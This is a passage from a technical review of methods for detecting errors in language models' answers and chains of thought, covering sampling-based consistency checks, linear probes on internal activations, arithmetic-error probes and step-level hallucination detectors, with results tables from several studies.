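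The step-by-step prompt consistently made SelfCheckGPT worse at detecting errors on TriviaQA. When answers were graded by text matching, the AUROC of its contradiction version fell from 0.82 to 0.78 for the smaller Llama, from 0.73 to 0.68 for Mistral, from 0.76 to 0.71 for the larger Llama, and from 0.71 to 0.54 for the DeepSeek model. Selection is a less likely explanation here because accuracy barely changed, rising from 79% to 82% for the smaller Llama and from 62% to 63% for the DeepSeek model. On PopQA, however, the smaller Llama's errors became easier to detect, with AUROC rising from 0.63 to 0.69.

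These experiments did not include semantic entropy. Their questions were mostly factual, so the results show how reasoning aloud affects the detection of factual errors rather than errors in the reasoning itself.

### Different routes to the same answer

One possible cause is that correct chains of thought can look very different. A GSM8K problem describes a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. One solution adds 3 and 4 and subtracts the sum from 16, while another subtracts 3 and then 4. Both end at $18, but neither text strictly implies the other. A monitor that groups whole solutions by mutual implication might count them as two answers and wrongly report uncertainty.

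Liu and colleagues favour this explanation. It fits their finding that word overlap beat semantic entropy in all six columns of their table, even though overlap ignores meaning. Because overlap is measured by degree, it can still separate similar chains from very different ones when strict grouping puts almost every chain in its own group.

If this is the cause, detection should improve when the monitor ignores the wording and compares only final answers or essential steps. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested both comparisons in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*. They trained a model to extract from each chain the shortest set of steps that leads to its answer, then measured how much the main chain's steps contradicted those in five other samples. The table shows the range of AUROC across five reasoning models on HotpotQA, whose questions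 require combining several facts.

| What the monitor compares | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning texts | 0.58–0.66 |
| Final answers | 0.74–0.78 |
| Extracted steps | 0.75–0.80 |
| Final answers, extracted steps and two further signals | 0.78–0.81 |

Comparing only the extracted steps raised AUROC by 13 to 19 points over comparing the full texts. This is good evidence that differences between full texts obscure useful signs of error. It is not good evidence that wording alone is responsible, because extraction also removes dead ends and speculation, and reasoning models produce a lot of both.

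Comparing steps can also reveal faults that comparing final answers would miss. In one HotpotQA example, three of four samples gave New York City as the answer, but the chains reached it by different routes and included unsupported claims. The AUROC figures do not directly measure this benefit, because Wang, Su and colleagues graded only the final answer.

Semantic entropy scored 0.52 to 0.56, close to chance, on the same five models and questions, even when applied only to final answers. SINdex, the answer-only method in the table, grouped the same answers by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning) and also accounted for how tightly each group held together. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) likewise replaces the test of mutual implication with distances between embeddings. Semantic entropy may therefore perform poorly because of how it groups answers,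 even when the samples contain useful disagreement.

Farquhar and colleagues faced a similar problem with biographies written by GPT-4, because repeated samples covered different parts of a person's life. They split each biography into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and computed semantic entropy over new answers to those questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. The method would be harder to apply to a chain of thought, since a step often makes sense only given the steps before it.

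### Settling on an answer before the end

Reasoning might also remove a model's uncertainty about a fact. Once its chain of thought contains "Wall 1991", the model will almost certainly answer 22, so the probability of that answer no longer reflects how uncertain the date was.

The pilot experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports this for detectors that look at a single answer. With step-by-step reasoning, the DeepSeek model's entropy over the answer options fell by 87% to 93%. It became more certain than Llama on all three sets of questions, although it made more errors. Its chosen answers also became much more probable on questions it still got wrong after reasoning.

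Repeated sampling is less exposed to this effect because each sample begins a new chain, and the next one may contain the right date. The method depends on separate chains reaching different answers. In one TriviaQA example, a model gave the wrong title for Walter Matthau's first film, and prompting it to reason raised its stated certainty from 0.2 to 1.0. Resampling still produced the right title, but only in 3 of the 15 answers sampled for EigenScore and 1 of the 20 sampled for SelfCheckGPT. If the other 19 SelfCheckGPT answers all gave the same title, the discrete semantic entropy would be only about 0.20 nats.

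Other results suggest that models often still vary their answers when they are unsure, even after reasoning. Wang, Su and colleagues also tested an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without step-by-step reasoning, and used only its final answers when it reasoned. With reasoning, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.70 to 0.77 on HotpotQA, from 0.81 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.62 to 0.68 on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. It fell from 0.86 to 0.77 on SQuAD, whose questions come from Wikipedia passages. If reasoning generally made models settle on one wrong answer across samples, we would expect the AUROC to fall on all four datasets.

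In mathematics, *ERR+* (2026) tracked how uncertain reasoning models were about each word. In correct chains of reasoning, uncertainty fell sharply after an initial period of exploration, while in incorrect chains it tended to stay high. Some of this uncertainty may be about phrasing rather than the solution, but a monitor could still use it as a warning sign.

### Errors that repeat

Sampling can't catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time, however well the monitor groups the answers. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Consistent to Detect*, using SciQ, a set of science questions, and TriviaQA. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Across four models, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

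A score near or below 0.5 follows largely from the definition of self-consistent errors, which have an entropy close to zero. Some correct answers vary, so they can look more suspect than these errors. The frequency of self-consistent errors is more informative. On SciQ, larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. As models improve, sampling may therefore miss a growing share of their errors. Probes on the models' internal activity also did worse on self-consistent errors, though they stayed well above chance.

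Tan and colleagues used only factual questions, so their result applies directly to false beliefs and other stable recall errors. A wrong method should also produce stable errors if the model applies it every time. A model that always counts both end years will answer 21 in every sample, so the entropy will be 0. A subtraction slip is more likely to vary between samples, which makes it easier to detect. Testing this prediction would require sorting reasoning errors by type, which Liu and colleagues did not do. Taking more samples did not improve results on AQuA, possibly because many errors there repeated, but differences in wording could also explain this.

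Repeated errors matter more when developers use agreement to decide what a model should learn. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) describes a method that samples several chains and computes semantic entropy over only their final answers. It divides the result by the logarithm of the number of samples to give a score from 0 to 1. If the score is low enough, the method uses the majority answer and a chain leading to it as training data. Comparing only the answers prevents different routes to the same answer from counting as disagreement, but if a model always counts both end years, its wrong answer would pass this filter and the model would then train on it.

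Asking a different model is a more promising check on repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made self-consistent errors. The second model does not need to know the right answer, because its disagreement is enough to flag a possible error. The check may work less well on wrong methods if different models learn the same misleading shortcut from similar textbooks and worked solutions.

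## Probes trained on factual answers and tested on mathematics

A probe reads a model's internal activity, so it could in principle flag a wrong answer even if the model gives that answer every time. Researchers often train probes on factual questions because the answers are easy to grade. Testing such a probe on mathematics shows whether recall errors and reasoning errors produce the same patterns in the model's internal activity.

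### How a linear probe is built

A language model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words), and each of its layers computes a set of activations for each token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each computes 4,096 numbers per token. To build a probe, researchers pick a layer and a token position, run the model on many questions and store the activations at that point. They label each stored set right or wrong, depending on whether the model answered the question correctly.

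A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, find the weights in about the simplest way possible. They average the activations for the questions the model answered correctly, do the same for the questions it got wrong, and subtract the second average from the first. The result, *w*, is a direction that points from "wrong" to "right". The score of a new question with activations *h* is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint *m* of the two averages:

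score = (*h* − *m*) · *w* ÷ ‖*w*‖

Suppose each token had only two activations, averaging (4, 5) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then *w* is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the midpoint is (2.5, 3). A question with activations (3.5, 3) scores (1 × 3 + 0 × 4) ÷ 5 = 0.6. The positive score places it on the "right" side, but 0.6 is a distance, not a probability. Other researchers use logistic regression, which fits the weights to the labels directly and converts the score into a probability.

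A probe that reads the last token of the question can only predict whether the answer will be right, because the model hasn't written any of it yet. If the model is about to write "1989 − 1969 = 30", the prediction can reflect a tendency to get such questions wrong, but not the error itself, which hasn't happened yet. A probe that reads the answer's own tokens can also respond to what the model wrote.

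### From trivia to word problems

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained forecasting probes on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA, with 10,000 set aside for choosing the layer. They tested the probes on three kinds of factual question (which country a city is in, when a notable person was born and which country won an Olympic event), on simple sums such as 5 plus 2, and on GSM8K's school word problems. The table gives the AUROC.

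| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Simple sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
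| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

The probes transferred well to cities and birth years, less well to medals, and hardly at all to GSM8K. Training on a few thousand trivia questions worked as well as training on the full set, and the GSM8K score stayed near chance at every training size. A classifier that saw only the text of the question did slightly better than the probe on TriviaQA for most models, but scored between 0.34 and 0.53 on the sums. The activations therefore contain information about the model's abilities that the wording of the question does not.

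The researchers interpret the GSM8K result as a sign that factual and arithmetic correctness have different directions inside the model. The results on simple sums complicate this interpretation, because sums are also arithmetic, and a probe trained only on trivia predicted success on them about as well as on cities. GSM8K problems differ from simple sums in requiring several steps, each dependent on the one before.

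Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a similar boundary when they varied the number of steps. Their probes judged statements supplied by the researchers, such as "The city of Paris is in France" or "37 + 15 = 52". In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on one-step sums separated true from false statements about cities with an AUROC of 0.96. But a probe trained on city facts failed when the model had to count how many of five listed cities were in a given country, although the task used the same kind of facts. Probes trained on two-step sums scored below 0.65 on three-step ones. The number of intermediate results the model must track seems to matter more than whether the subject is geography or arithmetic.

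### Other causes of the drop

Some of the drop on GSM8K comes from the choice of layer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues probed each model at the layer that worked best on TriviaQA, which for the 70-billion-parameter Llama was layer 76 of 80. At layer 32, the trivia-trained probe scored 0.63 on GSM8K, up from 0.50 at layer 76, and 0.98 on simple sums, up from 0.84. With the best layer for each model, GSM8K scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.68. These scores are optimistic because nobody would know the best layer in advance, but they show that the single-layer test understates how much transfers. Poulis and colleagues also found that the truth of statements about cities became readable in early layers and the truth of sums much later.

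Even probes trained on GSM8K had trouble predicting whether a model would answer its questions correctly. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on GSM8K and set a threshold, the probes classified 65% to 67% of cases correctly, against 50% for probes trained on trivia. Chance appears to be 50% here, since the trivia-trained probes scored almost exactly that for every model, however often the model was right. Training on trivia instead of mathematics therefore lowered accuracy, but accuracy was modest to begin with.

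The way the models answered may partly explain the result. They solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems, while a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 69% in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026). The most likely explanation is that the short worked examples in the prompt led the larger models to answer without writing out the steps. If so, the experiment tested how well probes predict whether such answers will be correct, and it provides little evidence about errors in a chain of thought.

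A probe can also rank answers well on a new subject but fail to separate right answers from wrong ones at its original threshold. On the city questions, the trivia-trained probe for Ministral had an AUROC of 0.84, but its accuracy was 50% with the threshold learned from trivia. Presumably the scores had shifted together, so that nearly all of them fell on one side of the threshold. Such a shift cannot explain the GSM8K result, because AUROC compares GSM8K questions only with one another.

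### Probes trained on mathematics

Probes can do well on mathematics when they are trained on it. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration, testing four models on ten datasets. It located the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, instead of always reading the last token of a response. The table compares a probe at the end of the question with one at the answer. The mathematics problems are a smaller set, unrelated to the MATH benchmark discussed below.

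| Model | Questions | End of question | Answer token | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.23 |

Waiting until the model had answered helped the probes on both factual questions and mathematics, but it helped two to four times as much in mathematics. This would make sense if a model usually either knows a fact or doesn't by the end of the question, but can still make a mistake while working through a calculation. Comparing the two subjects using probes that predict errors before the model answers therefore puts mathematics at a disadvantage.

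Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other nine datasets. The transferred probes seldom beat a much simpler detector, which uses the lowest raw score (logit) that the model gave to any token of its answer. The exceptions were mostly between tasks that call on similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Most of the probes' scores were above 0.5, which looks like partial transfer if they are not compared with the simpler detector. Transfer from TriviaQA to mathematics was better than transfer in the opposite direction, and the researchers could not explain why.

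Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested forecasting, but with logistic regression probes trained on mathematics. The probes read the last few tokens before the model's reply, and the researchers chose the layer and position using separate validation data. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, probes scored 0.85 for a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, 0.85 to 0.86 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort, and 0.74 for a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, scores for the same five set-ups ranged from 0.63 to 0.77, higher than those of the trivia-trained probes but clearly lower than on MATH.

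These results suggest that a signal exists in mathematics, but not where trivia-trained probes measure it. They do not show that transfer from facts to mathematics is unusually difficult, because probes can also transfer poorly between other kinds of dataset. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained only on TruthfulQA scored 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, two of them about science and the checking of factual claims, even though each had a readable signal of its own. Training on several datasets at once raised transfer by 23 to 42 points for three of the models. Transfer can also be poor between mathematics datasets. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe for the specialised Qwen model scored 0.79 when moved from GSM8K to MATH, against 0.85 for a probe trained on MATH, but the same move gave only 0.54 for gpt-oss-20b at medium effort.

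*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether models represent factual correctness along one direction or many. A failed transfer is somewhat consistent with either view, because a probe may miss a shared direction if its training set contains an easier clue.

### Correctness or difficulty

One such clue is how hard the question is. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones. A probe that can only tell easy from hard gives every hard question the same high suspicion score and every easy question the same low one. Pairing each of the 80 wrong answers with each of the 120 right ones makes 9,600 pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in 70 × 90 = 6,300 of them, and another 3,000 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) ÷ 9,600 = 0.81, although the probe cannot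 tell a right answer from a wrong one within either group.

An AUROC of 0.85 on MATH could therefore mostly reflect how difficult the problems are. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested a classifier that used only the words in the problem. For the specialised Qwen model, with the majority of five answers counted as its answer, this classifier reached 0.76 on MATH, against 0.85 for the probe, and 0.57 on GSM8K, against 0.78. The activations add information on both datasets, but on MATH the wording alone is already fairly predictive.

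They also used problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, rated for difficulty from human students' results. Probes recovered this rating very well (a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87) and the model's own success rate less well (0.40 to 0.64). The probes predicted gpt-oss-20b's failures better than the human ratings did. The probes therefore measure something closer to a question's difficulty for this model than its difficulty for people, but this is still a property of the question.

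The forecast may weaken when a model reasons for longer. For gpt-oss-20b, the average AUROC over three mathematics sets fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort. Much of that fall comes from a set of 30 competition problems. The model got only two of them wrong at high effort, so the AUROC on that set is very unreliable. The AUROC did not decline on MATH. It fell from 0.79 to 0.69 on the American competition problems, which is better evidence because that test set has almost 3,000 problems.

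Researchers can separate correctness from difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. If a model attempts a problem 30 times and is right 12 times, the difficulty is the same in every attempt. A probe on the question gives all 30 attempts the same score, so it cannot pick out the right ones better than chance, but a probe on the answer might. Orgad and colleagues ran almost this test, using the answer probe to choose one of 30 sampled answers to each question. This improved accuracy on trivia, mathematics and a set of sentences about occupations and gender. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some kinds of trivia question where the model showed no preference for the right answer. So at least part of the signal an answer probe detects is specific to the answer.

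Lugoloobi and colleagues used forecasts from a difficulty signal to decide which of five model set-ups should attempt each problem, and matched the accuracy of the best one on MATH at about 30% of the cost. As a monitor, though, such a signal would miss a slip on an easy problem and flag a sound solution to a hard one.

### A probe trained on names and dates

The best evidence for transfer from facts to mathematics comes from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). Its probes are designed to detect invented names, dates, quantities and citations in long answers. A version of Claude with web search marked which of these items it could support, and every token in an unsupported item was labeled "hallucinated". The probes score each token as the model writes it.

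The probes' training data came from fact-seeking prompts and included no mathematics dataset. Obeso and colleagues tested the probes on 500 MATH problems, scoring each written solution by the highest score the probe gave any of its tokens. A language model judged whether each final answer was correct.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.78 | 0.69 |
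| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Probe with small changes to the model's weights | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The linear probe did about as well on MATH as on the long factual answers it was built for, where it scored 0.85 and 0.87. For the larger Llama, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had found no transfer to GSM8K, using a probe at almost the same depth in the network. The two experiments differ in their training data and benchmark, but the most important difference is probably that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied their probe to the question alone, while the linear probe was applied to a full solution. The linear probe's performance on MATH suggests that factual and mathematical errors have something in common inside a model.

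It is less clear what the probe responded to. A maximum over many tokens tends to rise with the length of the text, and harder problems usually have longer solutions, so length alone might produce a respectable AUROC. The comparison methods did not include length. MATH errors are also not especially hard to detect by other means, at least when a monitor compares only final answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy with ten samples did as well as the probe.

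The labels contain errors too. In a check with 904 planted mistakes, the annotating model found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct items. Obeso and colleagues suggest that their probes may have picked up a broader signal of correctness, but they say the method does not explicitly target reasoning errors and call for further study. With specificity set at 0.90, the linear probes had sensitivities of 0.57 and 0.69 on MATH, missing 43% and 31% of the wrong solutions. The test did not check whether the highest-scoring token was near the actual error.

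### Detection scores that need no training

If transfer fails because a probe learns the wrong clue, a score that needs no training might avoid the problem. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) tested three such scores on Llama 3.1 8B. The hidden score and matrix entropy measure how spread out a response's activations are. The attention score measures how strongly each token attends to itself.

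The researchers wrote right and wrong answers to multiplication problems, questions about the year of a historical event, and questions about how often a word appears in a list. They made each wrong answer by adding a number to the right one, then had the model read the answers. The table gives the results for the largest errors.

| Questions | Best score | Layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Hidden score and matrix entropy | 30 | 0.92 |
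| History | Attention score | 16 | 0.75 |
| Counting | Attention score | 16 | 0.65 |
| All three together | Attention score | 30 | 0.60 |

Mathematics was the easiest subject and counting the hardest. The best layer differed between multiplication and the other two, which again suggests that a monitor fixed at one layer will work better on some subjects than on others. When the researchers pooled the questions, the hidden score fell to 0.57. The typical value of each score varied more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so a correct answer in one subject could look more suspect than a wrong answer in another.

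Yeats and colleagues largely removed this problem by comparing each answer with its neighbours. They changed the answer by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction, recalculated the score each time, and measured how much the original answer's score differed from the others. On the pooled questions, this raised the AUROC for detecting the smallest errors from about 0.55 to 0.96 with the two measures of spread and to 0.89 with the attention score. The method suits short numerical answers, but a chain of thought has no obvious set of neighbours. The model also did not produce the errors in this test, and its own errors may look different.

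### Truth or familiarity

A probe might also learn whether the model knows much about the subject of a question, which is a good predictor of whether a factual answer is true. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues noticed signs of this. Among the birth years Mistral got right, Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's scored highest, while questions that a model answered with "I don't know" clustered at the bottom of the scale.

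Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, designed an experiment to separate truth from familiarity. They had two small models complete factual statements and sorted the false completions by how much the model had relied on its associations with the subject. They measured this by blocking information from the subject's name and recording how much the model's predictions changed. If a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, it is probably drawing on a real association, since Obama has strong links to the city. If it gives a birthplace for someone it has learned nothing about, blocking the name changes its predictions little.

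The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama 3 8B.

| Signal | Errors built on an association | Errors without one |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

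Page views, shown in the last row, detected unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did, even though they require no access to the model. Much of the probes' success on obscure subjects could therefore come from detecting that the subjects are obscure. The probes did slightly better than page views on errors built on associations, so they may detect more than familiarity, but their score of 0.69 is too low to rely on.

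These errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall but nearly 30% of its errors on the most popular subjects. People presumably ask about those subjects more often, so these errors also matter more in practice than the overall figure suggests. In Reason's terms, some may be false beliefs and others lapses, in which a strong association displaces a fact the model has stored. This is consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding that probes do worse on errors a model repeats every time.

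Familiarity would also help to explain the gap between trivia and GSM8K. Solving the GSM8K problem about the girl who sells clips in April and May doesn't require knowing anything else about her, so a probe that had learned to recognise well-known subjects would have no basis for judging the answer. The good results on simple sums fit this account only if small numbers and common sums count as familiar, which none of these studies tested.

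The reasoning error most like the Obama example is using a familiar method where it does not apply, such as counting both end years. If probes respond to familiarity, they should detect this error less reliably than a subtraction mistake. The mathematics scores above cannot show whether they do, because the scores are based only on final answers and do not separate wrong methods from miscalculations.

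## Detecting arithmetic errors inside a chain of thought

When a language model picks the right method but gets one sum wrong, it makes the closest equivalent of a human slip. These errors are convenient to study because researchers can generate thousands of sums with known answers.

### Reading an error at the equals sign

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model with 26 layers. They gave it sums of two three-digit numbers with a total below 1,000, such as 327 + 471. The model got about 1% of them wrong. The hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of these 3,329 errors, so the probes only had to judge that digit. The probes used the model's activations at the equals sign, just before it writes its result.

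Four of the five detectors use two probes, one to estimate the digit the model is about to write and another to estimate the correct digit. The detector flags an error when the estimates differ. For the first digit of 652 + 185, for example, estimates of 7 and 8 would be flagged. The fifth detector is a single classifier trained to predict whether the model was right.

The second probe could read the correct digit more than 90% of the time in the last layers, even on a test set where the model often wrote a wrong one. The two numbers being added were already readable at layer 5, with 88% to 100% accuracy per digit, but the correct result became readable only much later, which suggests that the probe was not doing the addition itself. Sun and colleagues think the model has partial, noisy information about the right answer and sometimes fails to use it. The experiment did not rule out that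 the single classifier also learned which sums are hard for this model.

On sums alone, the detectors were near chance in the first layers, and most exceeded 90% accuracy in the last layers. The researchers then took GSM8K word problems that need only addition, replaced the numbers with three-digit ones, and had the model write each step as an equation. In one problem, the model added 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds of flour and got 2,745 instead of 2,645. Detectors trained on these chains stayed near chance until about layer 15, then rose to between 80% and 90% accuracy in the last layers.

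Detectors trained only on bare sums reached about 85% on the same chains. This is better evidence than the result for detectors trained on the chains. The researchers took the first wrong equation from each faulty response but the first equation from each correct one, so a detector trained on chains, unlike one trained on bare sums, could have learned to use a step's position as a clue.

In the experiment by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, probes trained on trivia had failed on GSM8K. The arithmetic probe here, by contrast, was trained and tested on the same operation, and it read the exact point where the model was due to give the result. When the model wrote its reasoning freely, the best detector's accuracy fell to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

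These test sets contained about as many wrong steps as right ones. In the model's ordinary output, 94% of the properly formatted steps were correct. If a detector had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 on such output, only about one in four of the steps it flagged would be wrong.

### Redoing the flagged steps

A flag is more useful if the model can then fix the error. Sun and colleagues ran one detector on 685 steps, and it flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. After each flagged step they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:", followed by the equation up to the equals sign.

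With the best messages, the model corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct results unchanged. When told that the step was definitely wrong, it corrected 16 errors and spoiled one correct result. People, by contrast, correct most of the slips and lapses they notice, according to SKYbrary's figures. The model may often have copied its first result, which was still in the text above, and this would explain why both right and wrong results tended to stay the same.

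Retrying whole solutions did not help much either. Yuan, Su and colleagues (*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026) trained a probe to predict whether a complete chain of thought on a math problem had reached a wrong answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.95 for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Retrying every problem lowered the model's accuracy from 60% to 57%, and using the probe to choose between the two attempts only brought it back to 60%. Even retrying only the answers known to be wrong raised accuracy by just one point.

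Yuan and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.79 from the first step alone, compared with 0.59 for a classifier given only the words of that step. The first step often comes before any error, so part of the signal probably reflects how hard the problem is for the model. Wrong attempts did score higher than right attempts at the same problem, but this model had both right and wrong attempts on only 18 problems.

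Changing a model's activations directly may sometimes work better than asking it again. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes one case in which researchers amplified an internal feature associated with multiplication just before a faulty subtraction, and the model then proceeded correctly. A single successful example does not establish a success rate.

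### Why a model can add correctly and still accept a wrong sum

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found in *The Validation Gap* that small models often fail to detect a wrong result in a text they read, even when their activations contain the right one. The researchers wrote short solutions to word problems that add two single-digit numbers, and asked four models for a one-word verdict on each.

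Some solutions contained a wrong sum but the right final answer, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Others had the right sum and a wrong final answer, or the same wrong number in both places. Each faulty solution was paired with a correct one, and the model got credit only if it judged both correctly. A model that called everything valid, or everything invalid, would score zero.

| Model | Wrong sum only | Wrong final answer only | Same wrong number in both |
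|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 61% | 59% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 99% | 99% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88% | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-3 Mini 3.8B | 90% | 89% | 41% |

All four models computed every sum correctly when asked to complete the equation. They were good at spotting two numbers that disagreed, but poor at spotting a wrong number that the text repeated.

Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the verdicts to a small set of attention heads, components that move information between tokens. These "consistency heads" are in the lower and middle layers and respond to whether the digits of the sum and the final answer match. The correct result becomes fully readable only in higher layers, so the model compares the two written numbers before it has worked out what the sum should be.

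They tested this explanation in two ways. First, they took the attention patterns of six consistency heads from a solution with a mismatch, amplified them, and inserted them while the smallest general-purpose model (Qwen 2.5 1.5B) read a solution with the repeated error. Its accuracy rose sharply, but not when they replaced six randomly chosen heads instead. Second, they copied activations from layer 22, where the correct result is readable, and added them at layer 1. This raised accuracy on repeated errors by about 81 points and only slightly lowered it on solutions where only the sum was wrong. The mathematical Qwen model and Phi-3 also improved a lot, and Llama improved modestly.

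The second test is good evidence that the models can use the correct result if it is available early enough. Timing explains the differences between models less well. Phi-3 was the best at catching repeated errors, and the correct result was partly readable in its middle layers. But the correct result was also somewhat readable early on in the mathematical Qwen model, which was the worst at catching these errors.

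These were small models that judged the arithmetic immediately. A model that writes out its check can first recompute the sum and then compare the two results in the text. The finding still explains why a probe, which can read the late layers, may catch an error that the model itself would mark as correct.

### How one slip spreads

Repeated errors are common in a chain of thought because each step builds on earlier results. Suppose a baker fills six trays with 12 rolls each, has 19 rolls left from yesterday, sells 31 and packs the rest in bags of ten. A model calculating the number of bags fails to carry a 1 in the second step.

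| Step | Working | Correct result | Sound given the previous line? | Sound given everything so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 12 = 72 | 72 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 72 + 19 = 81 | 91 | No | No |
| 3 | 81 − 31 = 50 | 60 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 50 ÷ 10 = 5 bags | 6 bags | Yes | No |

Only step 2 contains a mistake of its own, but that mistake makes three of the four results false. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls the mistake in step 2 a native error. Steps 3 and 4 contain accumulation errors, which means that their reasoning is valid but rests on a false premise.

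Test sets differ in how they label such steps. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, marks a later step as wrong if it uses an earlier error to advance the argument, and gives it the same error type as the original. A step that only restates the error counts as correct. By that rule, the baker's chain contains three calculation errors.

The choice of rule changes a monitor's measured sensitivity. A calculator that checks each line flags only step 2. Its sensitivity is 1.0 if the researchers count only slips and 0.33 if they count every false step. Under the second rule, an early slip in a long chain could dominate the figures for its error type, even though it is only one calculation error.

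### Scores for a step and for everything so far

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained separate probes for the two questions in the table. They collected more than 10,000 chains from three open models. The models had to combine several facts or solve puzzles, so the results cover many kinds of error besides arithmetic.

Claude 4.5 gave every sentence two labels. The first records whether the sentence introduces something wrong or unsupported, and the second records whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong. The second label can return to "sound" after a correction. At the end of the chain, it has to match whether the final answer is correct, so a chain with a repaired error counts as sound.

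The step probe reads an average of the activations in the current sentence, with later tokens weighted more heavily. The running probe reads the same average plus the step score. During training, it incurs a penalty if its score is lower than the step score:

penalty = max(0, step − running)² × step²

A step score of 0.9 with a running score of 0.4 gives 0.5² × 0.9² ≈ 0.20. A step score of 0.3 with a running score of 0 gives only about 0.008. High step scores therefore pull the running score up, while low ones barely affect it. In the baker's chain, an ideal step score would rise at step 2 and fall at step 3, while an ideal running score would stay high to the end.

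The table gives the AUROC for each score.

| Model | Step score | Running score, all steps | Running score, last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

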